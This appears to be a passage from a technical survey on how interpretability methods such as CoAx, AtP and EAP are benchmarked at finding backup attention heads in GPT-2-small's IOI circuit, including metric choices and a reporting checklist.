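CoAx measures the whole effect regardless of direction, but it also includes noise from all 192 dimensions. The answer-direction score includes noise from only one dimension, so it is better when the backup writes almost entirely along that dimension. When the backup writes elsewhere, the score misses most of the effect.

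Gong and colleagues found that, in each of the eight documented backup heads, less than 1% of the energy lies along the difference between the two names, with an average of 0.2%. They interpret this as placing the real heads at the bottom of the table. It would also help explain why a gradient score in the damaged model did poorly on these heads.

Two other results make that reading doubtful. According to the first version of the paper, the name-movers, which are known to write the answer, have about the same share, 0.2%. Ablating any head slightly changes the logits of thousands of tokens, so one direction accounts for a small part of the total even when it is the part that matters. The change in direct effect, which measures only the difference between the two names, found the documented backups with an AUC of 0.971. A small share along the answer is lost in the noise in the simulation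 but evidently remains measurable in GPT-2-small, so the gradient score's poor result in GPT-2-small probably has another cause.

### Circuits found by hand

Methods that search for whole circuits have been tested against known answers for longer. These tests usually label connections instead of heads. A connection counts as positive if it belongs to the known circuit, and the AUC is calculated the same way as for heads. If a method returns a set of connections instead of a ranking, researchers run it at many settings, from strict to lenient, plot the share of circuit connections it keeps against the share of other connections it keeps, and measure the area under that curve.

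The 2023 paper that introduced ACDC used this test with circuits that people had worked out by hand, including the IOI circuit. ACDC did about as well as subnetwork probing, an older method that uses gradient descent to learn which parts of a network to keep. EAP later outperformed ACDC in a similar comparison.

We can learn little about backups from these results, even though the hand-found IOI circuit contains them. Suppose a method ranks the 18 circuit members that are not backups above all other heads and scatters the eight backups at random among the rest. This method has no ability to find backups, but its AUC is (18 + 8 × 0.5)/26, or 0.85. If it put all eight at the very bottom, its AUC would still be 0.69.

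A hand-found circuit may also be only one of several valid answers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that when the inputs vary, a search method picks from a class of interchangeable circuits with different structures. It cites backup heads as an example of built-in redundancy. A method that returned a different but equally good circuit would lose credit for each connection that differs from the hand-found one.

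### Networks built around a known circuit

The alternative is to start from the circuit and make a network that contains it. Tracr, a tool from 2023, does this by compiling programs written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and neurons can compute. It calculates weights for a transformer that runs the program, so the circuit is known by construction. But most of the weights and activations are zero, which doesn't happen in trained networks, so a search method may find the circuit for reasons that don't apply to trained networks.

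Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, trained more realistic networks to follow such programs. Their benchmark has 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit. The training assigns each step of the program to a unit of the network and then repeats four operations:

1. Run the program and the network on one input, but give one program step and its assigned unit the values they have on a second input.
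2. Penalise the network if its output differs from the program's.
3. Give a unit with no assigned step its value from a second input, and penalise the network if its output is no longer correct.
4. Run the network normally, and penalise wrong answers.

Gupta and colleagues added the third operation to an earlier method. Without this operation, a network trained to compute 3x + 2 might compute part of the result in its assigned unit and the rest in units that are supposed to be idle. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main networks until the first three operations gave no errors on the validation inputs.

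On these 16 networks, ACDC found the circuit connections significantly better than plain EAP and both forms of subnetwork probing, and about as well as EAP-IG. This reverses the earlier result for EAP on hand-found circuits. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their networks are very small, possibly because training had removed every error. Small gradients would most affect methods that rely on the gradient at a single point. A method's rank can thus depend on where the labels came from, even in tests that don't involve backups.

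Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used the same idea in *MIB*, a benchmark that mainly compares circuits by their behaviour. They trained one network to contain a known IOI circuit and calculated the AUC for its connections.

| Method | AUC for circuit connections |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, gradient averaged over activations | 0.81 |
| EAP, average activations as replacements | 0.78 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.74 |
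| EAP, activations from a second prompt as replacements | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, gradient averaged over inputs | 0.71 |
| AtP on whole units, with averaged gradient | 0.62 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| AtP on whole units | 0.30 |
| Exact replacement of each connection | 0.28 |

Three random rankings averaged 0.44, so differences of a few hundredths between methods probably mean little. Surprisingly, the lowest AUC, 0.28, came from replacing each connection in turn, which measures exactly what EAP estimates. This method ranked the circuit's connections well below the others. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples, because the method is slow, or that testing connections one at a time misses how they work together. Random error from a small sample would pull the AUC towards 0.5, so it doesn't easily explain the low score. Missed interactions would fit a circuit with redundant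 connections, but the labels don't show which connections are redundant.

### Why these networks do not test for backups

InterpBench's version of the IOI circuit has three parts: one detects the repeated name, one passes on a signal to suppress it, and one raises the logits of the names that are not suppressed. It has no backup name-mover.

The training also discourages unplanned backups. Suppose the network learned a backup for one of its assigned units. When the first operation gives that unit its value from another input, the program's output changes accordingly. If the backup restored the original answer, the network would disagree with the program and the training would penalise it. The third operation would not detect the backup, despite looking stricter, because replacing a dormant unit while its primary works does not change the output.

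A program could contain a backup step, which training would then build into the network, but the published tests give no sign of this. When Gupta and colleagues replaced units one at a time, units in the circuit tended to have large effects and the rest had almost none. A dormant backup would belong to the circuit but have no effect when replaced. In both benchmarks, the AUC also treats everything in the circuit alike, so a high score shows that a method can find the parts a network uses for a task, but not that it can detect backups.

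The newest benchmark of this type was built for a different purpose, to test whether language models can explain a circuit that someone has already found. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, annotated 163 components in 84 semi-synthetic circuits with descriptions of what they do. That is about two annotated components per circuit, usually too few to include a primary, a backup and the steps that feed them.

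Researchers also need to take care when they turn known circuits into labels. InterpBench describes its circuits by their units, so labeling connections requires a conversion. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that keeping only the connections in the circuit's diagram can lose signals that the units need, so they kept every outgoing connection of each circuit unit. The ten converted circuits then gave the same answers as the full networks on at least 97% of new prompts. The choice of conversion changes which connections count as positive, so two studies can report different AUCs for the same method and network.

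The type of ablation matters too. Gupta and colleagues trained their networks by swapping in values from other inputs. When they set units to zero instead, some units outside the circuit affected the output. On one InterpBench task, Geng and colleagues compared the known circuit with altered circuits of the same size, judging each by how closely its outputs matched the full network's. This measure ranked the worse circuit higher in 1% of comparisons when they replaced everything outside the circuit with signals from other prompts, and in 72% when they used zeros. CoAx normally sets heads to zero, so a test of it on these networks would partly measure their response to a change that did not occur in training.

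### What a test with planted backups would need

No benchmark described so far combines a real network with deliberately built-in backups. The training method behind InterpBench could probably produce one. The program would contain a primary step, a backup step, and the rule from the gate example that the backup counts only to the extent that the primary is missing. The training would have to include cases where the primary is removed and cases where both are. The program would also need a value that means "failed", because swapping in a value from another input would leave the primary working and only change its answer. The test would have to remove the primary in the same way as the training did.

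The planted backups should vary in how dormant they are. If their effects in the intact network ranged from zero to half of what they become once the units they back up are disabled, a researcher could see how active a backup must be before a score computed on the intact network finds it. This would be more informative than finding only that the score fails.

Each backup also needs an inert partner with the same effect in the intact model, preferably in the same layer. If the partners match exactly, a score based on single-unit effects in the intact model must come out at 0.5. A value of 0.42 or 0.60 would indicate a flaw in the matching, not a property of the score. Gong and colleagues matched their controls this way when they checked the rebuilt labels, but not in the simulation.

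A unit's effect can grow after a removal for other reasons, and the simulation includes none of them. The most important decoy is the permanent duplicate, which CoAx would score like a dormant backup. Telling the two apart would require measuring the unit's own output. Whether a duplicate should count as a true backup depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour completely has to find both, while someone studying how networks respond to damage wants only the units that change. Including units that matter both before and after the removal would test whether subtracting the intact effect is worth a second set of runs. Including units that oppose the answer once the primary stops suppressing them would test whether a score distinguishes repair from harm.

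Researchers have to make all these decisions before anyone computes a score. The 2% threshold for the documented backups and the limit on how close a head in the rebuilt set may come to a primary were both judgement calls, and a small change to either can add a positive to a list of five or eight, or remove one. The designers of a planted benchmark could publish the labels' definition, the matching rule and the type of ablation in advance. They could also keep some networks private, much as Mueller and colleagues keep a hidden set of prompts, so that nobody can adjust a score to fit the answers.

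## Which measurements rank the known backup heads highly

Because nobody has built a network with planted backups, the eight documented backup heads in GPT-2-small remain the main test. Gong and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on them for the revised version of their paper. They scored the 141 candidate heads on four random draws of 96 IOI sentences and averaged the AUCs. All four draws use the same sentence template and eight labels, so comparing them shows how much a result depends on the names, places and objects in the sentences, but not how much it depends on which heads are labeled.

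### Ten scores grouped by the information they use

The last column of this table gives the average number of the 133 unlabelled heads that rank above a backup head, calculated as 133 × (1 − AUC). A random order would give about 67.

| Condition of the model | Score | AUC | Other heads above a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-movers present | Single ablation | 0.603 | 53 |
| Name-movers present | AtP | 0.650 | 47 |
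| Name-movers present | EAP-IG | 0.581 | 56 |
| Name-movers present | AtP* (GradDrop only) | 0.665 | 45 |
| Name-movers removed | Ablation effect | 0.758 | 32 |
| Name-movers removed | Gradient | 0.767 | 31 |
| Both, compared | AtP | 0.911 | 12 |
| Both, compared | AtP* (GradDrop only) | 0.938 | 8 |
| Both, compared | CoAx | 0.941 | 8 |
| Both, compared | Ratio variant of CoAx | 0.984 | 2 |

The gradient scores estimate a head's effect on the answer margin, while the ablation scores measure how much the whole output changes. The change in direct effect has an AUC of 0.971 and would also count as a two-state score, but it nearly repeats the measurement that produced the labels.

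With the name-movers in place, every score ranks the backup heads only slightly better than a random order does. GradDrop improves AtP's result by 0.015, and averaging the gradient along a path makes the ranking slightly worse. All four scores do much worse than a rule that prefers heads in the last three layers, which would reach 0.91.

A more accurate gradient probably wouldn't change this. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of AtP's error to how the rest of the network responds to a change, and adds a second-order correction that brings the estimate closer to the true effect of replacing a unit. But that true effect is a poor guide to which heads are backups, since ablating each head gives an AUC of only 0.603.

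### Removing the name-movers and subtracting the earlier effect

Ranking heads by the size of their ablation effect with the name-movers present (single ablation) gives an AUC of 0.603, and ranking by the size with the name-movers removed (the removed-state ablation effect) gives 0.758. CoAx, which uses the difference between these two sizes, reaches 0.941, and the ratio variant, which uses their ratio, reaches 0.984. Subtracting the intact effect therefore improves the AUC by 0.183, slightly more than the 0.155 gained from removing the name-movers. The gradient scores follow the same pattern, with AUC rising by 0.117 from removing the name-movers and by another 0.144 from comparing with the intact model.

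Subtraction helps because some heads matter a great deal in both conditions. An invented example shows what each calculation does with them.

| Head | Effect before removal | Effect after removal | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 5 |
| Always needed, steady | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| Always needed, grows a little | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.2 |
| Almost inert | 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 0.0007 | 8 |

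Ranking heads by the effect after removal puts both always-needed heads above the backup. Ranking by the difference between the effects before and after removal puts the steady always-needed head below the backup but leaves the other on top. Ranking by the ratio of those effects puts both below the backup, but it ranks an almost inert head first.

In GPT-2-small, heads 1.1, 1.10 and 5.1 are like the head that grows a little. All three were among the ten heads that CoAx ranked highest in the first version of the paper. They come long before the name-movers, so removing the name-movers cannot change their output, and Gong and colleagues measured no change in it. Ablating these early heads can still do more damage once the name-movers are removed, if later heads, such as the backups, then depend more on the early heads' output.

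The ratio variant leads CoAx by about 46 of the 1,064 pairs, which is weak evidence for preferring it. The lead comes from one set of eight labels, and the ratio is sensitive to noise when the effect in the intact model is close to zero, as it would be for a truly dormant backup. Gong and colleagues kept the difference as their main score because it has an exact connection to the interactions between heads.

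The AUC also depends on how CoAx measures size. In the first version, it fell from 0.91 to 0.80 when Gong and colleagues stopped subtracting the shift shared by all tokens. Weighting each token by its probability contributed only about 0.01.

### Giving gradients the same primary set

In the gate example, removing the primary raises the backup's derivative from 0 to 1, while the inert unit's derivative stays at 0. Computing the gradient both with and without the primary can therefore reveal a dormant backup. The two-state versions of AtP and AtP* make this comparison.

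CoAx leads the ordinary AtP* by 0.276. Giving AtP* the same primary set and two conditions that CoAx uses closes 0.273 of that gap, and the remaining 0.003 corresponds to about three pairs of heads. Nearly all of CoAx's advantage over AtP* on these labels therefore comes from its extra information, and very little from using ablation instead of gradients.

The first version of the paper argued the opposite, that scores which add up separate contributions from each unit cannot represent a backup, however one corrects them. Gong and colleagues had given one gradient score the same primary set as CoAx but computed it only in the damaged model, and it did far worse than CoAx. The comparison was unequal because only CoAx could subtract what each head was already doing in the intact model. The two-state results in the revised version remove the support for the argument.

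A fair comparison thus has to give every method the same information as well as the same test. If a researcher knows the primary set, every method should receive it and have access to both conditions. Otherwise, CoAx can't run, and the relevant results are those for the intact model.

When gradient and ablation scores use the same information, the choice between them depends on compute and on whether the right answer is known. If one backward pass counts as two forward passes, two-state AtP takes about 6 forward passes per sentence and two-state AtP* about 50, compared with 283 for CoAx. The difference is only seconds on GPT-2-small, but it would matter for neurons. CoAx doesn't require a known right answer, whereas the gradient scores need a margin to differentiate, so CoAx is easier to apply to behaviour that has no defined measure of success.

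### High rankings without any removal

Two measurements of the intact model do about as well as the two-state scores. Co-activation, the average absolute correlation between the size of a head's output and the size of each name-mover's output, has an AUC of 0.93. Ranking heads by their attention from the last position to the correct name has an AUC of 0.96, which means that about five non-backup heads rank above a backup head on average.

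| Score | Needs the name-movers | Needs the right answer | Removes the name-movers | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | no | no | no | 0.603 |
| AtP | no | yes | no | 0.650 |
| Attention to the right name | no | yes | no | 0.96 |
| Co-activation | yes | no | no | 0.93 |
| CoAx | yes | no | yes | 0.941 |
| Two-state AtP* | yes | yes | yes | 0.938 |

These results contradict the broad claim that the intact model contains no useful trace of its backups, but not the proof, which covers only a unit's own activation, its derivative and the effect of ablating it alone. Both measurements use information outside that set. Co-activation uses a relation between two heads, and the attention score uses the weights inside a head, along with knowledge of which word those weights should point to.

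AtP also uses the correct answer, so knowing the answer isn't enough to rank the backup heads highly. The attention score also requires someone to know that the answer appears earlier in the sentence and that the heads responsible attend to it. Researchers learned this about the IOI task by analysing the name-movers. The score has no obvious equivalent for tasks where the answer isn't a word in the text.

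Attention to the right name also shows only what a head reads, not what the head does with it. The documented backups give the right name an average of 0.19 of their attention, compared with 0.03 for other heads. But head 10.7, which lowers the logit of the name it reads, gives the right name 0.56, almost as much as the 0.61 from name-mover 9.9. The unlabelled head 9.8 gives it 0.21, more than the 0.09 from backup 11.2. The low figure for 11.2 fits Wang and colleagues' observation that this head attends more to the wrong name.

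Co-activation has a similar weakness, because heads that receive the same signal tend to vary together whether they support the answer, oppose it or do an earlier step. In the first version of the paper, the eight heads with the highest co-activation included three backups, but also both negative name-movers and head 8.10, one of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. The measure also uses absolute values, so it treats a head that falls when the name-movers rise the same as one that rises with them.

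How well co-activation works seems to depend on the circuit. Gong and colleagues also tested whether co-activation can identify pairs of heads with the same role. For the heads that detect a repeated word, its AUC was 0.32, while the interactions measured by ablating pairs of heads had an AUC of 0.97. Grouping heads by role is a different task from finding backups, but the low score is a reason not to expect 0.93 on every task.

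*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) tested whether signals of this kind identify heads that matter. Xu grouped heads whose attention became sharply focused on the same inputs, then ablated a group and compared the damage with that from ablating random groups of the same size. In Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, ablating the chosen groups did more damage. In OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its neurons, the group stood out clearly in the statistics, but ablating it improved the model's predictions.

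Attention patterns could mislead about which heads mattered. At one stage of training, some heads attended sharply to the previous word, but ablating them did no more damage than ablating random heads. Other heads mattered about two billion training tokens before their characteristic attention pattern appeared. Xu concludes that such signals can be used to propose a circuit, but that ablation has to confirm it. To confirm backups, one would have to remove the primaries before ablating them, since ablating all eight backups in the intact model lowers the margin of 2.57 by only 0.30.

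The weight-based estimate from Ahmad and colleagues also requires no removal, but it tracked the units' effects in the intact model about as well as their responses to the primary, so it may measure how important a unit is in general. They tested it against measured slopes rather than yes-or-no labels, so it has no AUC to compare with the others.

### Changing the primary set

CoAx could rank the backups well for a reason unrelated to the name-movers. All eight backups are late heads, and removing any three influential heads near the end of the network might make other late heads matter more. To check this, Gong and colleagues chose other sets of heads that matched the name-movers in depth, in the damage their removal does, and in how much it changes the output. With these sets as the primary set, the AUC was about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed and not simply on the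 size or location of the disturbance.

Among the other documented groups in the IOI circuit, the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name come closest to substituting for the name-movers, at 0.69. Both the name-movers and the backups use a signal from those heads, so removing those heads disturbs the input to both groups.

In the revised paper, leaving true name-movers out of the primary set did not lower the AUC. CoAx reached 0.94 with one name-mover in the set, 0.97 with two and 0.94 with all three. Adding outside heads does lower the AUC, so a researcher who is unsure whether a head belongs in the set might do better to leave it out.

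The good result from removing one name-mover fits the evidence that backup heads respond gradually. Their output already grows slightly when a single name-mover is missing, and a ranking requires only a difference in growth between heads, so it matters less how much of the repair has taken place.

### Changing the ablation and the sentences

Wang and colleagues replaced outputs with their averages because setting them to zero gave noisy results. Averaging removes information about which name the head is writing but keeps anything constant across the sentences, such as the fact that it is writing a name. A backup that responds to that constant signal could behave differently under the two methods.

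In practice, the choice made little difference to the ranking as a whole. The first version of the paper compared four replacements:

| Replacement for a head's output | CoAx | Single ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Average output | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Output from another sentence | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Random noise with the same mean and spread | 0.87 | 0.35 |

The single-ablation figures are lower than in the revised comparison, but the gap between the two scores is large for every replacement. Individual heads can respond differently even when the AUCs are similar, because one backup can move down the list while another moves up.

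Two other sentence templates gave AUCs of 0.93 and 0.92, compared with 0.94 for the standard one. They use different verbs and open with "After" or "While" instead of "When", but the task is still to name the person who receives an object. The result therefore doesn't depend on one exact wording, but it could still depend on this kind of sentence.

### Holding the normalisation fixed

The remaining control held the final layer normalisation's scaling factor at its value in the intact model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* treats rescaling by this layer as a separate source of recovery in the larger GPT-2 XL, alongside weaker suppression and the net response of the other heads and neurons. With the factor held fixed, CoAx's AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983, and an average of about two other heads ranked above a backup, down from eight. The AUC should have fallen if CoAx had mainly detected the rescaling.

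If rescaling enlarges every head's effect on the logits by 2%, the sizes CoAx measures grow by about 4%, because it squares the effects. A head with a size of 0.50 then gains 0.02 without changing its behaviour, as much as a backup that doubles from 0.02 to 0.04. Holding the normalisation factor fixed removes that gain. Taking ratios stops it from affecting the ranking, because a uniform 4% increase multiplies every ratio by 1.04 and leaves their order unchanged. This may partly explain why the ratio variant and CoAx with fixed normalisation reach almost the same AUC.

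## How much an AUC based on eight heads can establish

Every AUC for the documented backups depends on where eight heads land in a list of 141. For each backup, let n be the number of other heads that rank above it. Since there are 133 other heads,

AUC = 1 − average of n/133

Each wrongly ordered pair out of the 1,064 lowers the AUC by 0.00094, and a backup that drops from first place to last lowers it by 0.125. CoAx's AUC of 0.941 therefore means that about 63 pairs are in the wrong order.

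The AUC does not show how those errors are spread over the eight heads. For example, two invented rankings can each have 64 wrong pairs, but with the errors spread differently over the heads.

| | One backup missed | All backups slightly too low |
|---|---|---|
| Places of the eight backups | 1 to 7, and 72 | 9 to 16 |
| AUC | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Backups in the top eight | 7 | 0 |
| Average precision | 0.89 | 0.34 |

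Someone who inspects only the first eight heads would find nearly all the backups with one ranking and none with the other.

CoAx's errors in the first version of the paper were closer to the left-hand column. Gong and colleagues found documented backups in places 1, 2, 6 and 10, a fifth by place 15 and a sixth by place 20. These six heads account for at most 33 of the roughly 97 wrong pairs behind that version's AUC of 0.91. The last two backups therefore cause about two-thirds of the wrong pairs and must have more than 30 other heads above them on average.

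### The top of the list

In the revised comparison, CoAx has an AUC of 0.941 but puts only four of the eight backups in its top eight. Its average precision is 0.557, compared with 0.098 for ordinary AtP*, which uses only the intact model.

With r as a backup's place in the list,

average precision = 1 − average of n/r

This measure differs from the AUC only in dividing by r, the backup's rank, instead of 133. Three other heads ranked above a backup lower its score by 3/4 if the backup is in fourth place, but by only 3/40 if it is in fortieth.

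A random order of the 141 candidates has an expected average precision of 0.087. This is higher than the usual chance level, the share of backups among the candidates (8/141, or about 0.06), which is accurate for long lists with many positives. With only eight backups, a single one that ranks near the top by chance raises the result noticeably. AtP* therefore does hardly better than a random order by this measure, although its AUC of 0.665 seems somewhat better than the chance level of 0.5.

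Top-k recall, the share of true backups that appear among the first k heads, is easier to interpret than AUC. In the first version, CoAx found three of the eight backups in its top eight heads, four in its top ten and six in its top 20. A random list of 20 would contain 1.1 on average. But the other 14 heads in the top 20 were not documented backups, so a researcher would still have had to check all 20.

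Gong and colleagues tried such a check. They kept a head only if its output grew by more than 5% after they removed the name-movers and if ablating it then reduced the answer margin. Five of the top 20 heads passed, and four of those were documented backups. Precision, the share of backups among the heads kept, rose from 0.30 to 0.80, but the number of backups found fell from six to four. A high precision means little without the number of heads kept. The check also rejected head 11.2, which CoAx ranked first, because ablating it in the damaged model slightly raised the margin.

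### The dispute over imbalanced data

Researchers in machine learning and biology have long argued about whether to prefer precision-based measures when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can mislead because people misinterpret specificity, the share of negatives that a method correctly leaves out. Even at 95% specificity, a method would wrongly include about seven of the 133 negative heads, almost as many as the eight backups it is meant to find.

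*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the ROC-AUC for the same reason when the proportion of false detections must stay low. It also rejects the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision approximates, because that area rewards high precision at each level of recall. The paper's goal is the highest recall for a given limit on false detections.

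*Evaluating link prediction* (2025) provides some empirical support for the worry. It compares measures of how well methods predict missing connections in a network. As the data became more imbalanced, the AUC agreed less with precision at the top of the list. On an email network, two methods performed comparably overall, but one was clearly better near the top when positives were rare.

The opposing view is that imbalance is the wrong reason to choose between these measures. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) used simulations and a real case to argue that critics have misinterpreted the difference between ROC and precision-recall curves. If the number of non-backups grows tenfold and their scores keep the same distribution, the AUC stays the same because a backup still outranks the same share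 of non-backups, but average precision falls because more non-backups rank above each backup.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that when a negative is ranked directly above a positive, swapping the two improves the AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but improves the area under the precision-recall curve more when the pair is nearer the top. The choice between the two measures therefore depends on whether mistakes near the top matter more than mistakes lower down.

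With eight backups, moving the first backup from second place to first raises average precision by 0.0625, while moving the last backup from place 101 to place 100 raises it by 0.0001. Either move raises the AUC by 0.00094.

McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend the AUC for general comparisons and when missing a positive is a serious error. They recommend the precision-recall area when false positives are the main concern, as in choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests. They also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found the claim that the precision-recall area is better for imbalanced data in 424 of them, 167 of which gave no citation for it.

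Their advice fits the backup problem better than a general rule about imbalance does. Testing one more head on GPT-2-small takes a fraction of a second, so a false positive wastes little time, while a missed backup may spoil the analysis. The AUC is therefore a reasonable summary for someone who will test the high-ranking heads, but a poor one for someone who will call the top eight "the backups" without testing them. Average precision can also mislead, because a score can do well by finding the four backups that most resemble name-movers and lose little for ranking an unusual one such as 9.7 far down.

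The number of heads also matters when comparing AUCs across models. In a model with 1,024 heads, three primaries and eight backups, an AUC of 0.941 would mean that about 60 other heads rank above an average backup, compared with eight in GPT-2-small.

### What each error estimate varies

Gong and colleagues report several estimates of uncertainty, and these differ widely because each one varies something else.

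| Estimate | What varies | Result for CoAx |
|---|---|---|
| Spread across prompt seeds | Names, places and objects in the sentences | Standard deviation 0.004 |
| Bootstrap over heads | Which candidate heads are in the list, and how often | 0.885 to 0.986 |
| Label permutation | Which eight heads carry the label | p below 0.0001 (first version) |
| DeLong test against AtP* | Which heads the two AUCs come from | p = 0.16 (first version) |

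A prompt seed is the number that starts the random choice of sentences. The AUC's spread across seeds is 0.004, or about four pairs of heads, so 96 sentences are enough to measure each head's effect on this template. In the first version, 32 sentences gave an AUC of 0.90, and adding more beyond about 64 did not raise it further. Changing the template had a larger effect, with two alternative wordings giving AUCs of 0.96 and 0.88 in that version.

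The bootstrap repeatedly draws a new list of heads from the existing one, with replacement, and recomputes the AUC each time. One list may include head 11.2 twice and omit head 9.7. Any given backup is missing from about a third of the lists. The resulting interval is 0.101 wide, or 107 pairs, because the AUC depends heavily on which few backups are present. This is the better of the two figures for judging how well CoAx would rank other heads of the same sort. But the bootstrap treats the heads as independent draws from a larger population, while the eight backups belong to one circuit and respond to the same name-movers.

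In the permutation test, Gong and colleagues kept the CoAx scores fixed and moved the eight labels to random heads 10,000 times. The shuffled AUCs averaged 0.50, and 95% were below 0.68. None reached CoAx's 0.91, so chance agreement with the labels is not a plausible explanation for it. All four revised AUCs for the intact model are below 0.68, so a random order of heads would match or beat each of them more than 5% of the time.

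The DeLong test compares two AUCs measured on the same heads. For each backup, it computes the share of non-backup heads ranked below it, and for each non-backup head, the share of backups ranked above it. It estimates the uncertainty of each AUC from the variation in these shares, and it accounts for the two scores tending to misrank the same heads. In the first version, the AUCs of CoAx and AtP* differed by 0.094, which the test could not distinguish from zero with eight backups. A larger difference of 0.26, between CoAx and a gradient score computed after removing the name-movers, gave p = 0.002.

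The same paper also compared CoAx and AtP* with a paired test that treats each seed as one independent observation. CoAx won on all four seeds, and the test gave p = 0.021. The test used an average difference of 0.081, although the AUCs listed for each seed give 0.094. Gong and colleagues called this the appropriate test, but it is narrower than the DeLong test. It supports the claim that CoAx would beat AtP* again on these eight heads if the names in the sentences were changed. Drawing more seeds takes seconds and could make the p-value arbitrarily small, but the number of backups would stay the same.

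All of these estimates come from one model, GPT-2-small, and one task, IOI, so they can't show how much the AUC varies between circuits or between models. Measuring that variation would require labelled backups in several circuits and several models. The simulation with 100 planted backups has enough positives for a precise comparison, but only of simulated units.

### Two versions of the same test

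The two versions of the CoAx paper show how much can change even with the model, the task and the eight labels held constant.

| Score | AUC, first version | Spread across seeds, first version | AUC, revised version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0.33 | 0.004 | 0.60 | +0.27 |
| AtP | 0.60 | 0.032 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| EAP-IG | 0.70 | 0.020 | 0.58 | −0.12 |
| AtP* (GradDrop only) | 0.82 | 0.031 | 0.67 | −0.15 |
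| CoAx | 0.91 | 0.004 | 0.94 | +0.03 |

Single ablation's AUC changed between the first and revised versions by nearly 70 times its spread across seeds. The five scores came in the same order on all four seeds in the first version, but EAP-IG fell from third place to last in the revised one, so agreement across seeds was weaker evidence of a stable order than it seemed.

Some conclusions also changed with the protocol. The first version described single ablation as ranking the backups near the bottom, but in the revised version it ranks them slightly above the middle. AtP* fell from well above the 0.68 threshold to just below it. CoAx came first among these five both times, but its lead over AtP* grew from about 100 pairs to about 294.

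Gong and colleagues changed several settings between the versions.

| Setting | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Where CoAx reads a head's effect | Averaged over all token positions in the sentence | Once per sentence, where the name is due |
| Tokens counted | The 192 most likely in the intact model | All 50,257 |
| Sentences | Four draws of 96 | Four draws of 96 with different seeds |
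| EAP-IG | Five forward and five backward passes in total | Head outputs scaled down one layer at a time |

The reading position changes what an importance score measures. An average over all positions includes a head's effect on predicting every other word in the sentence, such as "store" or "gave", while a score read at the end measures only its effect on predicting the name. The EAP-IG calculation also changed. Five steps for each of 12 layers require about 60 forward and 60 backward passes, so the earlier version cannot have treated each layer separately.

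Neither version changes these settings one at a time, so the cause of each shift is unknown. The AUC of single ablation stayed between 0.323 and 0.335 on the first version's four seeds, so new sentences alone are unlikely to explain the rise to 0.60. The AUC of CoAx varied by no more than 0.01 across runs with 96, 192 and 384 tokens, but that test did not cover the whole vocabulary or the other scores. Some scores' AUCs rose and others fell, so applying the same correction to all of them would not reconcile the two versions.

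To compare a new score with CoAx, a reader therefore has to compute the new and old scores under the same settings, preferably with the same code, rather than use the published 0.941 as a fixed target.

### Which heads count as candidates

The AUC also depends on the heads that the backups have to beat. All eight backups are in layers 9 to 11, along with only 25 of the other 133 heads, so 81% of the pairs compare a late backup with an earlier head:

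AUC = 0.19 × AUC within layers 9 to 11 + 0.81 × AUC against earlier heads

The rule that simply prefers the last three layers has a total AUC of 0.91 because it scores 0.5 at separating backup heads from other heads in those layers and 1 at separating them from earlier heads. CoAx scores 0.91 within those layers and 0.941 in total, which implies about 0.95 against the earlier heads. The two totals differ by only 0.035, although CoAx provides a good deal of information about which late heads are backups and the rule provides none.

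The AUC within the late layers is therefore more informative. It is computed from 8 × 25 = 200 pairs, each made up of a backup head and another late head. CoAx orders about 18 of these pairs wrongly, so an average backup has two or three of the 25 other heads ranked above it. Random orderings of the 33 late heads have a mean AUC of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.12, and CoAx's AUC is more than three standard deviations above that mean.

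Removing the name-movers cannot change the output of earlier heads, which is a good reason to leave those heads out of the candidates. Moving them to the bottom of CoAx's list would raise its AUC from 0.941 to 0.98, about the same as the ratio variant's, without measuring the backups any better. Two papers that used the same score but defined the candidates differently could easily report AUCs this far apart.

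Depth also weakens the tests against chance. The label permutation spread the eight labels over all 12 layers, so the rule based on depth alone would pass it easily. Gong and colleagues calculated a probability of about 0.00009 that 20 heads picked at random would include six or more backups. If the 20 heads were picked only from the 33 late candidates, they would include 4.8 backups on average, and six or more in 30% of selections. A stricter permutation test would move the labels only among heads in the same layers.

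Some unlabeled heads may also be backups that the original analysis left out. In the first version, heads 11.1 and 11.6 were among CoAx's top five, and both appear on the list of backups that Gong and colleagues rebuilt from the intact model. Counting them as negatives puts 12 pairs in the wrong order, which lowers CoAx's AUC by 0.011. Counting them as backups would raise the number of backups in its top ten from four to six. Missing labels therefore affect precision at the top of the ranking much more than they affect the AUC, which is another reason to report both.

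### A reporting checklist

A paper that ranks backups should state:

- the place of every labelled backup in the list, which takes one line for eight heads and lets readers calculate the AUC, average precision and top-k recall themselves
- the number of backups and other candidates, the rule for including a candidate, and the chance level of each measure
- the AUC of a rule based on depth alone, and the AUC of each score among heads in the same layers as the backups
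- whether each score received the primary set, the right answer or both
- the type of ablation, the position and tokens at which the score reads the output, the templates and seeds, and the code for every baseline
- the spread across sentences and the interval over heads as separate figures, along with the number of circuits and models tested
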